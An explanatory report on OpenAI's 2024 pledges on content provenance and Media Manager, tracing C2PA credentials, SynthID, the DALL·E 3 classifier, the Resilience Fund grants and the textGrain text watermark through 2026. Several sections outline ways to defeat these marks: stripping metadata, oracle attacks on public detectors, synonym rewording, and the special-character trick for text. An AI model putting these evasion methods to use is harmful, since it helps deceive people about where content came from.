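# OpenAI's May 2024 pledges on content provenance and Media Manager

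## What did OpenAI promise in May 2024?

On 7 May 2024 OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, published two posts about generative AI, which is software that produces text, pictures, sound or video on request. In *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024), the company promised labels, watermarks and detection tools to help people recognise what such software has made. In *Our approach to data and AI* (2024), it promised Media Manager, a tool that would let owners identify their works and include them in AI training or keep them out.

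Solving one of these problems does not help with the other. An illustrator who sees a reliable "made with AI" label on a picture still does not know whether her drawings were used to train the model. A tool that lets a film studio withdraw its archive from training does not help a voter judge a suspicious video.

Provenance is information about where a piece of content came from and how it was made or edited. Software can store that information in a file as metadata alongside the content, like the date a camera adds to a photograph. Metadata can disappear when someone copies or converts the file. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) maintains an open technical standard, also known as C2PA, for signed records of a file's origin. The record attached to a particular file is called its Content Credentials. A watermark is a signal in the content itself, usually invisible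 to people and readable by a detector. A classifier is a model that estimates from the content alone whether an item belongs to a class, such as images made by OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 3. Its false positive rate is the share of items outside the class that it wrongly flags.

An opt-out arrangement lets a developer train AI models on a work unless its owner objects. The most common way to object is through robots.txt, a file in which a website's operator tells automated crawlers which pages they may use.

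OpenAI has since added an update, dated 4 August 2024, to the top of its provenance post. The California State Senate's website has a copy of the May version, and the pledges are worded the same in both.

### The setting

By May 2024, people were using DALL·E 3 inside ChatGPT, and OpenAI had shown but not released a video model, Sora. VentureBeat reported that selected partners were trying Sora and that one had just made a music video with it. The journalist Casey Newton noted in *Inside OpenAI's fight against deepfakes* that the US presidential election was less than six months away.

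OpenAI was also facing lawsuits over copyrighted writing in its training data, filed by the Authors Guild in September 2023 and The New York Times that December. In the data post, OpenAI maintained that "legal precedents and sound public policy make learning fair use", referring to the American doctrine that permits some copying without permission. On that view, the company had no legal duty to ask anyone. It presented Media Manager as a contribution to a "social contract for content in the AI age", which was weaker than a legal obligation and which OpenAI could define for itself.

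OpenAI's promises about marking AI-made media predated May 2024. On 21 July 2023, the White House announced voluntary commitments by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to *Tech titans promise watermarks to expose AI creations* (2023), an agency report in The Star. Under the fifth of the eight commitments, set out in full in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies would build "mechanisms that enable users to understand if audio or visual content is AI-generated", using robust provenance, watermarking or both. They would also develop tools to determine whether a particular item came from their own system, and work with industry peers and standards bodies towards a common technical framework. The mark had to identify the service or model that made the content, but not the user.

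The commitment excluded text, as well as audio and pictures that nobody would mistake for reality. It applied only to models more powerful than those already on the market, which for images meant anything beyond DALL·E 2. It also covered only systems that a company introduced after developing its marking method. DALL·E 3 reached ChatGPT users in October 2023, some months before OpenAI began adding C2PA metadata to its images, so on a strict reading the company labelled those images without having promised to. The commitment set no completion date and no penalty.

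Even so, much of the provenance post seems to describe how OpenAI was carrying out the fifth commitment. The seat at C2PA corresponds to the clause on standards bodies, the metadata to the clause on marking, and the classifier to the clause on detection tools. None of the eight commitments concerns copyright or consent to training, so OpenAI made the Media Manager pledge on its own.

### The pledges

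OpenAI mixed things it had already done with things it meant to do, and only one of its future tools came with a date.

| Pledge | What OpenAI undertook | Standing on 7 May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| C2PA steering committee | To take a seat and help develop the standard | Done that day |
| Metadata for Sora | To add C2PA metadata to Sora's videos | Plan without a date, tied to the model's broad launch |
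| DALL·E 3 classifier | To let outside researchers test it | Applications opened that day; access to follow |
| Tamper-resistant watermarking | To develop and apply marks that are hard to remove | Plan without a date; an audio watermark already in one limited preview |
| Societal Resilience Fund | To fund AI education, jointly with Microsoft | Launched that day with $2 million |
| Media Manager | To let owners include works in training or exclude them | Plan with a date: "by 2025" |

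The committee seat is the easiest pledge to check, because C2PA (2024) announced it the same day. OpenAI joined Adobe, the BBC, Google, Intel, Microsoft, Publicis Groupe, Sony and Truepic on the committee. A seat gives a company influence over the standard but does not by itself get any content labeled. OpenAI had already begun attaching C2PA metadata to DALL·E 3 images earlier that year.

OpenAI wrote that it would add the metadata to Sora videos "when the model is launched broadly", and it controlled when that would happen. The pledge did not cover clips that partners might publish during the preview. It also committed OpenAI only to adding the metadata. In the same post, OpenAI conceded that people can remove the metadata and said that platforms and other intermediaries would have to help retain it for viewers to see it.

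OpenAI invited a first group of testers, "including research labs and research-oriented journalism nonprofits", to apply for access to its classifier and study how well it worked and where it failed. In OpenAI's own early tests, the tool had detected about 98 per cent of DALL·E 3 images. VentureBeat reported that applications would close on 31 July and that applicants would get decisions by 31 August. The programme gave ordinary people no way to check a doubtful picture, and OpenAI's post did not promise a public version. A research programme was at best a preliminary step towards the White House text's aim of enabling "users" to understand what they are looking at.

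Watermarking is the vaguest item. OpenAI said it was developing watermarks that aim "to be hard to remove" and gave audio as its example. It had already built a watermark into Voice Engine, a voice model then in a limited research preview, but it named no other product that would carry one and did not specify how much tampering the watermark should survive. A reader in 2024 therefore could not have said what would count as keeping or breaking this promise.

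Of the pledges, Media Manager had the firmest timing and the most ambitious description. Since the summer of 2023, OpenAI had let web publishers block its crawler through robots.txt, and it said it took those signals into account each time it trained a new model. But OpenAI said this opt-out fell short because many creators do not control the sites where their work appears, and other people quote, remix and repost it elsewhere. For example, a photographer can block crawlers from her own website while copies of her photographs remain on other sites. Media Manager would instead identify the copyrighted works themselves, whether text, images, audio or video, across many sources.

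OpenAI said of Media Manager, "Our goal is to have the tool in place by 2025". That ordinarily means before 2025 begins, a little under eight months after the post, though it could be read generously as by the end of that year. OpenAI acknowledged that the tool would need "cutting-edge machine learning research" and said further choices and features would come "over time". Media Manager was the only unbuilt tool in either post for which OpenAI gave a target date.

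### The Societal Resilience Fund

OpenAI and Microsoft described their $2 million fund differently. OpenAI said it was meant "to drive adoption and understanding of provenance standards", including C2PA's. Microsoft (2024) wrote about AI education "among voters and vulnerable communities" in a year when two billion people would vote. It presented the fund as follow-through on the White House commitments and on the Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in the 2024 Elections, an agreement among technology companies.

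OpenAI named three recipients: Older Adults Technology Services (OATS), which is part of AARP, an American organisation for older people; International IDEA, an intergovernmental body that supports democratic institutions; and Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies, academics and civil society groups. Microsoft also listed a fourth, C2PA.

C2PA received $500,000, a quarter of the fund, according to *How C2PA Helps Combat Misleading Information* (Ramaswami, 2024), an article for the Linux Foundation. Both donors sat on C2PA's steering committee. The money was for a public campaign explaining watermarks, provenance records and how the two work together. This grant fits OpenAI's stated purpose better than any of the others. C2PA appears to have published no account of what the campaign produced or whom it reached.

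OATS reported a grant of $450,000 to train Americans over 50 in the basics of AI. It later listed the results in *Empowering Older Adults through Accessible Technology*: ten classes, a printed guide and two videos. Several of the classes were available in Spanish, Chinese and Vietnamese as well as English. Judging by their titles, two classes, "AI and Disinformation" and "Is That AI?", dealt mainly with spotting fakes. Three others taught people to use ChatGPT or Google's Gemini. OATS also tested participants' knowledge at the beginning and end of the project, which could show whether the teaching worked, but it gave no scores or attendance figures.

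International IDEA used its grant to train election officials. *AI for Electoral Actors* sets out five workshops, in Kuala Lumpur, Tirana, Johannesburg, Panama City and Dakar. The first ran from 18 to 20 November 2024, about two weeks after the American presidential election, and the second in early December. Microsoft had justified the fund by pointing to the 2024 elections, but most of them were over before the first workshop.

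International IDEA's *Annual Activity Report 2024* lists a project called "Fostering public awareness and all-of-society electoral resilience to AI", nearly the same words Microsoft used for the grant. The project had a 2024 budget of €369,268 and spent €230,428. The difference was carried over because three of the five events fell in 2025. The entry does not name the donor, and one year's budget may not equal the whole grant.

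International IDEA has reported more about its results than the other three. It completed the workshop series in 2025, according to *Building electoral resilience from Africa to Latin America for the artificial-intelligence era*. In *Democracy in Practice* (2026), its outcome report for 2025, it credited the fund and described a community of nearly 200 electoral officials from more than 70 countries, who had helped to draft a blueprint for the use of AI in elections. Microsoft had announced the fund as a defence against deceptive AI content, but the outcome report deals mostly with how election authorities can responsibly use AI in their own work. The sessions did cover disinformation, and International IDEA noted in *AI Literacy for Electoral Actors* that participants in Tirana worried about it more than those in Kuala Lumpur, who were more optimistic about AI generally. Nobody seems to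 have measured whether any electorate became harder to deceive.

Partnership on AI was to spend its grant on updating its Synthetic Media Framework, a set of voluntary practices for making and sharing AI-generated media, and on collecting examples of the framework in use. In November 2024, it released five case studies, including one from Microsoft, on how to tell audiences that AI has made or altered something (Partnership on AI, 2024). Partnership on AI's *Annual Report 2024* gives a total of 16 case studies for the year, but ten date from March, two months before the fund existed. A last round, from Google and the civil society groups Meedan and Code for Africa, appears in Partnership on AI's *PAI annual report 2025* (2026). The organisation did not credit the fund in its November announcement or its 2024 report, and it does not seem to have disclosed the size of its grant. Outsiders cannot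 tell how much of this work the grant paid for and how much would have happened anyway.

The two grants with published amounts add up to $950,000. The other $1.05 million went to International IDEA, Partnership on AI and perhaps others, as both donors used the word "including" when they listed the recipients. No full list of grants from either company has been found, nor has any evaluation of what the fund achieved.

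In *Partnering with AARP to help keep older adults safe online*, published on 26 September 2025, OpenAI mentioned the fund in one sentence, without giving results. It also announced a multi-year programme with AARP and OATS that included more training across the country, grants to local groups, and a yearly survey of how older Americans use AI. The programme opened with a video on using ChatGPT to spot scams. OpenAI did not mention provenance standards, the reason it had given for the fund sixteen months earlier.

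## How do the origin labels work, and did OpenAI adopt them?

OpenAI adopted C2PA's origin labels, called Content Credentials, for its images and videos. In 2026 it added an invisible watermark and a public tool that checks files for both. Its coverage of Sora was patchy, though, and tests in 2025 and 2026 found that social media platforms usually removed the credentials from uploaded files.

### One picture and its record

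In its August 2024 update, OpenAI illustrated the system with a DALL·E picture of a caterpillar that a user had edited to add a Santa hat. C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, describes what happens to such a file at each stage.

When DALL·E generates the caterpillar, OpenAI's software writes statements about the picture, including which tool made it and what the tool did. It also calculates a hash, a short code derived from the image data. Changing even one pixel would give a different hash, so the hash ties the statements to this exact picture. The software then lists the statements in a "claim" and signs it with a private key, a secret number that only OpenAI should hold. The statements, claim and signature make up the Content Credentials, which the software stores in the image file.

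Anyone who receives the file can check it with a program that C2PA calls a validator. The program recalculates the hash and compares it with the one in the record. It then checks the signature with the public key that matches OpenAI's private key. Finally, it checks whether the signer's certificate came from an authority on C2PA's list of those that validators should trust. Without this last check, a forger could sign a record with their own key and write OpenAI's name in it.

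Adding the hat changes the pixels, so the first hash no longer matches them. OpenAI's software writes a new entry with a new hash and signature, and keeps the old entry in the picture's history. In OpenAI's example, the updated record names DALL·E and lists the edit and a conversion to another file format. If someone drew the hat in a program that does not support C2PA, the old entry might survive, but a validator would find that it no longer matched the picture.

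In a footnote to the May post, OpenAI described this process as attaching "an encrypted attestation" of where the content came from. "Digital signature" is the better term, because encryption makes information unreadable to people without the key, whereas anyone can read the caterpillar's record. The private key stops other people from producing OpenAI's signature, and the signature exposes later changes. OpenAI used more accurate wording in August, when it called metadata "cryptographically signed". A signature does not stop someone from deleting the record.

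### What the credentials can prove

Valid credentials show that the holder of a particular key signed the record and that the signed material has not changed since. For a picture signed by OpenAI, they are good evidence that it came from OpenAI's software, but not that the scene is real or the caption accurate. In the Microsoft report *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) stress that people's trust in the content should depend on how far they trust the signer. A signature also covers only what the signer chose to record, and *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) points out that checking it cannot reveal events that nobody recorded.

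Even the narrower guarantee has weaknesses. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) tested the specification and several validators and concluded that C2PA did not meet its own security goals. In one example, a photographer had used a Nikon camera to sign an AI-generated image. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025, but months later Adobe's checking tool still reported the signature as valid, while another validator reported it as invalid. The standard makes checking for revoked certificates optional.

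The same researchers replaced the timestamp on a signed image without invalidating the signature. They were also able to change the location stored in a photograph from a Google Pixel phone, because the standard lets manufacturers leave some parts of a file outside the hash. Credentials can also expire. A file from a pilot programme run by Arizona's Secretary of State passed the check in January 2025 and failed it a year later. Golaszewski and colleagues advise against relying on C2PA yet for journalism or legal evidence. None of their main examples is a forged OpenAI record. For someone only checking whether a picture came from ChatGPT, missing credentials are the more common problem.

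Missing credentials do not show where an image came from. It may be an ordinary photograph, the output of a generator that does not use C2PA, or a DALL·E image that has lost its credentials. Screenshots and most uploads strip credentials, and file conversion can too, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).

### What happens on the platforms

Reporters for The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) made one video with Sora and confirmed that its credentials included "Created using Generative AI" and "Issued by OpenAI". In October 2025, they posted it to eight platforms using the default settings. All eight removed the credentials. Only YouTube warned viewers, and it put the words "Altered or synthetic content" in a description that they had to click to open. A single clip cannot establish how often platforms fail, but the consistent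 result suggests that removing credentials is normal practice rather than an accident. Google, Meta and Microsoft, which all own social platforms, sat on C2PA's steering committee at the time.

Two larger audits measured how often platforms showed their own labels. In autumn 2025, Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, published 516 posts containing AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms labelled 169 of them, about a third. Andy Parsons of Adobe told Indicator that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it only internally.

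Indicator's reporter posted more than 200 items made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI for the second audit, *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* (March 2026). LinkedIn and Pinterest did best, each labelling 67 per cent. YouTube labelled about half and TikTok about a third, while Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images. Every platform except Instagram had improved since October. Whether an item was labelled depended partly on the device used to upload it.

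Platforms did not always recognize labels that followed the shared standard. OpenAI and Google used the same vocabulary to record the use of AI in C2PA metadata, but Pinterest detected only OpenAI's labels, according to *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* by IPTC, the news industry body that maintains the vocabulary.

*Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) reports the most recent test. On 21 September 2026, the researchers used ten AI tools to make 17 realistic images and videos of a person walking down a street. They uploaded these to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube from empty accounts and looked for labels 24 hours later. The platforms had labelled 36 of 59 uploads, or 61 per cent, although 15 of the 17 files carried signals the researchers could detect. Instagram, the weakest platform in March, now labelled 14 of 17.

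Instagram and X labelled both OpenAI's image and its video. YouTube did not label the video, and TikTok labelled neither the image nor the video, even though it lists C2PA metadata among its detection methods. In total, four of the seven uploads were labelled, but seven uploads are too few to rank OpenAI against other companies.

Rijsbosch and colleagues also downloaded the posts again and found that most of the original signals were gone, except those that OpenAI's and Google's checking tools could read. So a platform may strip a picture's credentials even if it labels the picture correctly, and a copy downloaded from there and reposted elsewhere would then lack them too.

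### Sora

OpenAI put the Content Credentials it had promised on some Sora videos, but not all. When it launched the second version of Sora in the autumn of 2025, it said that all Sora videos carried C2PA metadata. The Washington Post reported that the version for software developers added neither the metadata nor the visible Sora watermark. In *OpenAI does not appear to be applying watermarks honestly*, a Sora user reported that videos downloaded from the website with the visible watermark had no C2PA data, while downloads without the watermark, available to subscribers on the $200 Pro plan, did. This was one person's test, but it used both C2PA's command-line program and the public Content Credentials checker. The Post did not specify which kind of download it had used, so its finding does not necessarily conflict with the user's.

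OpenAI also put invisible marks in Sora videos and said it could detect them "with high accuracy". It kept the detector for internal use, so a viewer who came across a Sora clip without its metadata could not check it for the mark.

On 24 March 2026, OpenAI announced that it would close Sora. The company wanted to narrow its focus, and Sora was using a lot of scarce computing power, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). NPR's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026) reported that the app had also drawn objections over deepfakes, and that OpenAI had restricted videos of public figures after their families and an actors' union complained. The app and website closed on 26 April, and developers' access was set to end on 24 September, according to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*. Old Sora clips can still circulate, but OpenAI's public checking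 tool does not support video.

### Conformance and SynthID

OpenAI made its largest changes after deciding to close Sora. On 19 May, it announced in *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) that it had become a C2PA "Conforming Generator Product". It also began adding SynthID, an invisible watermark developed by Google DeepMind, to images from ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and its API, through which developers use its models. On the same day, it opened a preview of the public checking tool.

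Some news reports confused conformance with OpenAI's seat on the C2PA steering committee. The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google's SynthID*, for example, presented the seat as new, but OpenAI had held it since May 2024, as it confirmed in *Supporting Europe's work in ensuring a trustworthy AI ecosystem* (2026). Conformance applies to OpenAI's products, which C2PA puts on a public list if they meet the specification and a set of security requirements.

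Conformance should make it easier for platforms to recognise OpenAI's credentials. C2PA froze its temporary list of trusted certificates on 1 January 2026 and now encourages validators to distinguish those older certificates from the ones that conforming products use. However, conformance is weaker than an independent audit. Golaszewski and colleagues found that C2PA relies largely on companies' own reports of compliance and does not examine a product's source code or how it works.

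SynthID embeds its signal in an image's pixels, so the signal can survive a screenshot even when the metadata is lost. In July 2026, a SynthID mark helped expose a hoax image of US senator Mitch McConnell after people had shared screenshots of it on several platforms, according to The Next Web's *Google's SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake*.

On 31 July, OpenAI extended SynthID, Google's watermarking technology, to audio from ChatGPT and its API, and let developers run checks from their own software. This wider rollout came more than two years after the Voice Engine watermark. In October 2026, OpenAI added watermarks to ChatGPT's text in the European Union, where the law now requires them.

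The system excludes several API models that OpenAI plans to retire soon, including two image models, gpt-image-1 and gpt-image-1.5. Watermark coverage varies for OpenAI models used through Microsoft's Azure cloud service.

Metadata and watermarks fail in different circumstances, so using both makes sense. The caterpillar's credentials can show that DALL·E made the picture and that someone later edited it, but a screenshot would erase that history. A watermark might survive the screenshot and show that an OpenAI tool had processed the picture, but it wouldn't show that the hat was added later. Heavy cropping or compression can destroy the watermark, but the credentials may still identify the source if the editing software has preserved or updated them.

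Young and colleagues recommend linking credentials and watermarks more closely. A watermark can hold an ID number that leads to a stored copy of the signed record, so a checker could recover the caterpillar image's full history from a screenshot. C2PA's specification allows this. OpenAI describes its credentials and watermarks as complementary signals, but it does not appear to offer this kind of recovery.

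### What the checking tool cannot conclude

Anyone can upload an image, an audio file or a PDF to OpenAI's checking page. The tool looks for OpenAI's credentials, a SynthID watermark or both, depending on the file type. In PDFs, it looks only for the credentials.

According to OpenAI's *Content provenance*, the more detailed version for developers classes an image's credentials as trusted, valid, invalid or not present, and reports the watermark separately. It counts credentials as "detected" only if they are trusted or valid, name OpenAI as the issuer and record AI generation. A photograph with trusted or valid credentials from a camera therefore produces "not detected".

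A positive result does not prove that AI made the picture. In August 2026, OpenAI said on its help page that a signal showed that its tools had generated or exported the content. By November, it had changed the wording to "processed" and warned that a signal does not show how much of the content its tools had generated or edited. For example, if someone uploads a genuine news photograph to ChatGPT and asks for a small change, the new file may carry OpenAI's signals even though nearly everything in the picture is real.

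That makes deliberate deception possible. Young and colleagues describe "reversal" attacks, in which someone makes authentic material look synthetic or synthetic material look authentic. A politician's supporters could run an embarrassing photograph through an AI editor, then cite the watermark as proof that the photograph is fake. The researchers suggest that checking sites should show which parts of a picture were edited. OpenAI's tool can show the issuer, the model and the time of generation when those details are available, but its documentation doesn't describe any way to see where the edits are.

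A negative result does not rule out that AI made the file. The file may predate OpenAI's signals, come from a product that does not add them, or have lost them through editing or sharing. Another company's model may also have made it. The tool cannot identify who made a file, recover the prompt or establish whether a caption is true.

A public detector also helps people who want to defeat it. They could alter an image slightly, check it and repeat until the tool no longer finds the watermark. Young and colleagues call this an "oracle attack" and advise companies to add safeguards, such as multiple watermarks, before opening a detector to everyone. OpenAI limits how many checks developers can make and tells them not to use repeated queries to remove a watermark.

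At first, people also had to guess which company's tool to try. In July 2026, Google's Gemini chatbot could recognise SynthID marks only from Google's own tools, so anyone checking a ChatGPT image had to use OpenAI's site, according to Lead Stories' *Google Gemini SynthID detector confuses results within same chat* (2026). On 7 October, Google opened a separate SynthID detector to the public. *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* (Kohli, 2026) describes it as covering Google and its industry partners, and *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* (Simons, 2026) reports that it can read marks from OpenAI, NVIDIA and the South Korean company Kakao. The detector still gives the same result for an ordinary photograph and an image from a generator that does not use SynthID.

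## How well can OpenAI's detectors recognise its own output?

OpenAI's 2024 image detector did well in the company's own tests. But at the error rates OpenAI published, where DALL·E 3 images are rare, about half the images it flagged would not be from DALL·E 3. The text watermark OpenAI announced in October 2026 is detectable in most long, unedited passages, but in few long passages that have been reworded.

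### The DALL·E 3 classifier

Credentials and watermarks are signals that OpenAI's software adds to a picture, so a checking tool only has to find them. A classifier relies instead on patterns in the pixels. Its developers train it on pictures from a generator and pictures from elsewhere until it can tell them apart. It then estimates how likely it is that a new picture came from the generator, and the developers decide how high the estimate must be to count as a match. This can work on a picture that has lost its metadata and never had a watermark, but the answer is always an estimate, and an ordinary illustration may resemble DALL·E's work.

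In tests that OpenAI reported in May 2024, the classifier caught about 98 per cent of DALL·E 3 images and wrongly flagged less than about 0.5 per cent of images made without AI. It also flagged about 5 to 10 per cent of images from other companies' models. Compression, cropping and changes in colour saturation made little difference. Other edits could reduce performance, but OpenAI gave no figures.

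OpenAI also didn't disclose how many images it used, what they showed or which other generators it included. The "non-AI" images could have been holiday photographs or digital paintings, and paintings are presumably easier to mistake for DALL·E's output.

Even if the rates are accurate, how far a user can trust a flag also depends on how common DALL·E 3 images are among the pictures being checked. Suppose a newsroom checks 10,000 images, of which 100 came from DALL·E 3, 1,000 came from other AI models and 8,900 involved no AI. The classifier would correctly flag 98. It would also wrongly flag 50 to 100 images from the other models and about 45 of those that involved no AI, assuming a rate of 0.5 per cent for the latter. Only 40 to 51 per cent of its flags would be right. The table compares this with a collection in which half the images came from DALL·E 3.

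| Images | Flags when DALL·E 3 is rare | Flags when DALL·E 3 is common |
|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 98 of 100 | 4,900 of 5,000 |
| Other AI models | 50–100 of 1,000 | 50–100 of 1,000 |
| No AI | about 45 of 8,900 | 20 of 4,000 |
| Share of flags that are right | 40–51% | 98–99% |

Most of the images wrongly flagged in the newsroom come from other AI models. Even if the classifier never flagged a human-made picture, between a third and a half of its flags would still be wrong. The flags would be right more often for a newsroom that only wanted to know whether AI had made a picture, since 77 to 82 per cent of the flagged images would be AI-made. But the classifier would miss at least 900 of the 1,000 images from other models. An unflagged picture almost certainly didn't come from DALL·E 3, but it could easily have come from another model.

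### What became of the classifier

OpenAI seems never to have named the labs and journalism groups that received access, and no independent evaluation from the programme has been found. OpenAI is therefore the only source for the 98 per cent figure, which describes an early version of the classifier. The company also does not appear to have announced what happened to the classifier.

In May 2026, OpenAI presented its public checking tool as building on what it had learned from the classifier preview. Unlike the classifier, the public tool looks for signals added to an image. It therefore can't identify a DALL·E 3 picture from 2024 that has lost its metadata, though the classifier might have recognised it.

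Outsiders have at least been able to test the newer tool. In August 2026, after a California law began requiring large AI providers to offer detection tools, Indicator examined thirteen companies, including OpenAI, and concluded that the tools needed improvement.

### The text watermark OpenAI held back

OpenAI withdrew an earlier text classifier in 2023 because of "its low rate of accuracy", according to Information Age, the Australian Computer Society's magazine. Neither of the May 2024 posts promised a replacement.

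In its August 2024 update, OpenAI said it had developed a text watermark and was still deciding whether to use it. It called the method "highly accurate", even after local changes such as paraphrasing, but "trivial" for bad actors to circumvent. They could translate the text, have another AI model reword it, or ask the original model to put a special character between every two words and then delete the characters.

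OpenAI also said a watermark could stigmatise the use of AI as a writing aid by people who are not native English speakers. Better accuracy would not remove this objection, because a more reliable detector would expose more people who had used ChatGPT to polish their English with no intention to deceive.

OpenAI was considering signed metadata as an alternative, and argued that it would produce no false positives. A watermark detector can be wrong by chance. If it wrongly flagged one human-written text in a thousand, checking ten million such texts would produce 10,000 false accusations. Metadata can also survive a complete rewrite of the document, but it is easily lost in copying, as it is with pictures. OpenAI said its work on text metadata was at an early stage and that it had given priority to pictures, sound and video, which most people considered riskier.

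### The European marking rule

Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act then forced a decision by requiring providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format, so that it is detectable as AI-generated. The rule has applied since 2 August 2026, but a later regulation gave systems already on the EU market before that date until 2 December to comply (Ball, 2026, *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*).

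The Act lets providers choose their method and requires only what is technically feasible, according to Adobe Experience League. It also exempts systems that assist with standard editing, and The Next Web reported that the European Commission gives grammar correction as an example.

In June 2026, the Commission published a code of practice on how to meet the duty. OpenAI announced its support on 11 June, but asked that the code stay "grounded in methods that work in practice". By August, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft had also signed up, and OpenAI had told ChatGPT users that it planned to extend its origin signals to text, Information Age reported.

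On 5 October, OpenAI announced in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* that it would add an invisible watermark, textGrain, to eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU over the following weeks. Developers anywhere could opt in for selected models. Rijo (2026) noted in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that OpenAI had not explained what made text "eligible" or named the models. OpenAI said it was "not making text watermarking a global default at launch", so it would not watermark ChatGPT text outside the EU.

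### How textGrain marks text

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability and then draws one at random. textGrain uses a secret key to influence the draw and adds no hidden characters.

*AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”* (樊, 2026), an interview in China Science Daily with Xiang Li, first author of OpenAI's technical report, gives a simplified example. A model completing "The weather today is very ..." is equally likely to choose "warm" or "cold". Half of the possible keys raise the chance of "warm" to 70 per cent, and the other half lower it to 30 per cent. Averaged over all keys, each word still has a 50 per cent chance. With any one key, though, the model's choices are biased in a way that a detector with the same key can predict.

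*TextSeal2* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) describes how the real system chooses among thousands of tokens. The software combines the key with the last few tokens, uses the result to sort the vocabulary into blocks, and gives the blocks scores that look random. It then shifts probability towards high-scoring blocks and draws the next token. Anyone with the key can recreate the blocks and scores from the finished text, without seeing the prompt.

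textGrain limits how far the key can shift the odds through an "entropy budget". Entropy measures how open a choice is. An even choice between two words has one bit of entropy, while a 70–30 choice has about 0.88, so the key in Li's example uses up about 12 per cent of the model's freedom. In an older method by Scott Aaronson and a colleague, Kirchner, the key and the preceding words determined the next token completely. That gives a strong signal, but the same prompt can produce the same answer every time. textGrain accepts a weaker signal in return for more varied answers. OpenAI found no meaningful loss of performance on standard benchmarks when it tested the watermark on its Astra model.

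To check a passage, the detector converts each token's score into a number Y between 0 and 1. It then calculates a total, set out by Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*:

T = −Σ ln(1 − Y)

In text without the watermark, Y is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range, and each token adds 1 to the total on average. Watermarked tokens tend to add more. A 400-token human passage should score around 400, with about a 1 per cent chance of exceeding 448. A detector with a 1 per cent false positive rate would therefore set its threshold at 448, an average of 1.12 per token. For 200 tokens the threshold is about 234, or 1.17 per token, because the average varies more by chance in a short passage. A detector can therefore pick up a fainter watermark in a longer passage.

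The method works poorly when one next word is much more likely than any other. After "two plus two equals", almost all the probability is on "four", so the key can barely affect which word is chosen. Such cases are common in mathematics and computer code.

### How often the detector finds it

At a target false positive rate of 1 per cent, OpenAI's detector found the watermark in about 80 per cent of 200-token passages (roughly 150 English words) on psychology, and about 95 per cent of 400-token passages (roughly 300 words). OpenAI reported "substantially lower" rates for mathematics.

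Editing reduces detection far more. In a test on 400-token passages, detection fell from 92 per cent to 66 per cent when OpenAI replaced a tenth of the words with synonyms, and to 17 per cent when it replaced a quarter. One reason is that each token's score depends on the tokens before it, so changing one word also changes the scores of the next few. If each score depended on three earlier tokens, for example, random changes to a quarter of the text would leave only about 32 per cent of the tokens with their original scores. The special-character trick from 2024 probably works the same way, because deleting the characters changes the context of every word.

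A teacher might check 1,000 essays of about 300 words, 100 of them copied straight from ChatGPT with the watermark on. At the rate for psychology text, the detector would catch 95 of the copied essays and wrongly flag 9 of the other 900, so about 91 per cent of its flags would be right. If the 100 students had each replaced a quarter of the words with synonyms, it would catch 17 and still wrongly flag 9. About a third of its flags would then be wrong, and it would miss 83 of the copied essays. As Li put it, the watermark is mainly useful against people who paste AI text without changing it.

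OpenAI said textGrain "matched or exceeded" the other methods it had tried, including SynthID for text, but Rijo found no figures for the comparison. Sander and colleagues at Meta, who were presenting a competing watermark, ran their own comparison on 200-token answers from an open model, with a stricter false positive rate of 0.1 per cent. textGrain and SynthID each had a detection rate of 89 per cent, and Meta's method had 91 per cent. All three rates are higher than OpenAI's 80 per cent despite the stricter test, which shows how much detection rates depend on the model and the text.

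The gap widened when the Meta team used speculative decoding, a common way to speed up a model by having a smaller one draft tokens for it to accept or reject. Detection fell to 67 per cent for textGrain and 50 per cent for SynthID, compared with 89 per cent for Meta's method. OpenAI's own procedure for speculative decoding raised textGrain's detection to 84 per cent, but produced about 5 per cent fewer tokens in each round.

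Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee proved that heavy editing can make textGrain, at least in its basic form, undetectable by any method in some texts where Aaronson's older watermark would still be detectable. As a rough guide, in a 10,000-token text where the model had about a one-in-ten chance of departing from its most likely next token, about 1,000 watermarked tokens would have to survive the editing for textGrain to be detectable, against about 320 for the older method. The proof concerns very long texts, so it can't give a detection rate for an ordinary essay. The two researchers also showed that a watermark can preserve some of the model's freedom without this loss of detectability, which suggests that OpenAI could improve the design.

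### Who can use the detector

Researchers and expert organisations can apply to use OpenAI's text detector, and the company decides case by case. The detector reports only whether it found an OpenAI watermark, and doesn't identify the user or reveal the prompt. OpenAI said it kept the detector from the public because of "the risk of missed watermarks and false positives". Li added that unlimited access would allow oracle attacks on text, as it does on images.

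Aaronson, who used to work at OpenAI, told EUobserver that he was "gratified" that the law passed but "disappointed" that the public had no effective detection tools (Byrne, 2026, *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise*). Ball makes a similar complaint about marks that only machines can read. Someone who receives a watermarked text learns nothing from the watermark without a detector.

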